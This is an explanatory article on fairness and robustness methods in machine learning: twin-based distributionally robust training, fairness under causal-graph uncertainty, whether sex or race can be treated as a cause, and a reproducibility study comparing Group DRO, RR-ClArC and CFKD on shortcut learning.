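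where sex is 1 for men and 0 for women. A man with education 1 and income 1 has an academic talent of 0 and an earning talent of −2. According to the equations, a woman with the same talents would have education 0 and income −2. Adding up the differences in education and income puts these two people 4 units apart. Ehyaei and colleagues call them twins and define the distance between them as 0, because they differ only in sex and its effects.

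The distance between two people depends only on the difference in their talents. The worst case covers every distribution reachable by moving people an average distance of at most δ. Replacing someone with their twin adds no distance, changing their talents adds some, and changing their label is not allowed.

Searching all these distributions directly would be impossible, so the team proved a duality theorem that simplifies the problem. In its simplest form, the worst-case loss equals

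min over λ ≥ 0 of {λδ + average over people of max [loss after the change − λ × distance moved]},

where the inner maximum covers each person's twins and every possible change in talents. The number λ acts as a price for each unit of distance. Instead of searching over distributions, the method looks for one price and the worst change for each person.

For linear equations and common losses for linear models, the answer is simpler still. The worst-case loss is the average of each person's highest loss among their twins, plus δ times a penalty on how strongly talents affect the score. Suppose the score is

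b_S × sex + b_E × education + b_I × income.

Changing someone's sex from 0 to 1 raises education by 1 and income by 3, so it changes the score by b_S + b_E + 3b_I. Twins get equal scores only if this sum is zero. A model with a weight of 1 on income and 0 on education would have to subtract 3 from every man's score. Leaving sex out of the model would not make it fair in this sense.

Unlike a worst-group objective, this one compares each person with a hypothetical twin, so it doesn't directly use a group's size or average loss. But the twin keeps the original person's label. If sex affects the outcome, as it does for some diseases, the twin might have had a different label, and the objective would then penalise correct predictions.

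Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method on census records (the Adult dataset), the COMPAS criminal-justice data and synthetic data. They measured the share of people for whom someone very similar, by the method's distance measure, would get a different decision. Over 100 runs, this share was lower with their method than with average-loss training and two other robust methods, though accuracy was slightly lower than with average-loss training. For the two real datasets, they had to estimate the equations, and the fairness measure relied on the same estimates. The test therefore shows that the method achieves its own objective, but it could not have revealed a mistake in the equations.

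They also proved that the method still works with estimated equations if the estimated distances converge to the true ones as the data grow. The distances will not converge, even with more data, if the graph omits an important common cause.

### When nobody knows the graph

Data can rule out some causal graphs but are often consistent with several. Suppose A influences B and B influences C. A and C are then related, but not among people with the same value of B. The same pattern would appear if C influenced B and B influenced A, or if B influenced both A and C. But if A and C both influenced B, they could be unrelated overall and related among people with the same value of B.

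Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, deals with the remaining graphs by guarding against the worst of them. The aim is that setting a sensitive attribute to a different value, by intervention, would not change the distribution of predictions. Estimating the effect of such an intervention requires adjusting for the right variables, and these depend on the graph. The method lists possible sets of variables to adjust for and minimises

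average loss + λ × max over m of U_m(θ),

where U_m(θ) is the estimated unfairness when adjusting for set m. This is another worst-case objective, but the maximum is over causal explanations instead of groups. To reduce the number of statistical tests, the method looks for arrows between clusters of variables instead of individual ones.

On three real datasets, the method had the highest average AUC and the lowest average unfairness of the five methods that tried to make predictions fair without the full graph. The largest gain was on German credit records, where the method reduced measured unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065 compared with unconstrained training, while the AUC hardly changed (0.762 and 0.760). On Adult, unfairness fell from 0.030 to 0.014, but AUC also fell from 0.874 to 0.829, and two earlier methods had already reached an unfairness of 0.015. Chikahara calculated these scores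 using graphs from previous research, so their accuracy depends on whether those graphs are correct.

The method also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two of the features. This is a strong assumption, because the double-headed arrows throughout the literature on disparities often represent such variables.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much a fairness audit depends on the graph. The method resamples the data many times, estimates a graph from each sample and repeats the audit with each graph. If the results vary widely, the audit is unreliable. Even if they agree, the graphs could all be wrong in the same way, because every run uses the same assumptions about hidden causes.

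### Whether sex or race can be a cause

Many of these methods need more than a correct set of arrows. Ehyaei's twins require knowing what a particular man's education and income would have been if he had been a woman. This could mean that he would have grown up as a girl, or only that an employer would have read a different name on his application, and the answers could differ greatly. The question is harder still for race, if belonging to a race partly consists of having a certain social position and history. There may then be no way to change someone's race while keeping everything else about them the same.

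Makar and D'Amour call this a "conceptual ambiguity" and avoid it by requiring only that a model's loss stay the same when the link between sex and disease changes, for example because a hospital sees a different mix of patients. This doesn't involve imagining the same patient with a different sex. Pfohl and colleagues avoid the problem by using double-headed arrows for group membership.

Chikahara's method works without individual twins, but only if an intervention on race or sex is meaningful. Users can also declare some features admissible, such as strength tests for a physically demanding job, so that their influence does not count as discrimination. Choosing which features are admissible is an ethical and legal decision that cannot be derived from a causal graph.

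### Correcting the misleading feature directly

A developer may not need a full graph if someone can identify the misleading feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares Group DRO with several methods that act on that feature. Group DRO also uses knowledge of the feature to choose its groups, but it can only reweight existing images.

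One of the alternatives, RR-ClArC, finds the direction in a network's internal representation that corresponds to the misleading feature, then penalises the network for responding to changes in that direction. Another, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), creates new training images:

1. An image generator changes each image just enough to reverse the network's decision.
2. A teacher judges whether the correct label has really changed.
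3. If it has not, the network must have responded to a misleading feature, and the new image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains again on the larger dataset.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task difficult. Except for one medical dataset, which they left unchanged, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images from each rare group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for the versions with one rare group and, in the last row, for the unchanged dataset.

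| Task and misleading feature | No correction | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark squares, background | 12.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, watermark | 1.0 | 42.7 | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| Blond hair, gender | 40.6 | 43.0 | 66.1 | 67.9 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint | 42.1 | 75.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

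Across all nine versions of the datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 22% without correction, 48% with Group DRO, 61% with RR-ClArC and 63% with CFKD. Group DRO did best on one of the cancer datasets, where CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy. Creating new images usually helped more than reweighting existing ones, probably because a rare group had only eight images to reweight.

The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which evaluated about four new images for every original. A human expert would have to make thousands of such judgements. The team also put group DRO at a disadvantage by applying it to networks that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

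Group DRO and RR-ClArC need to know which images contain the misleading feature. The team tried to label the images automatically by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each decision, but the labels were too poor to use for four of the nine versions. Choosing the settings was also difficult. With two validation images in a rare group, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a method's score depended partly on luck.
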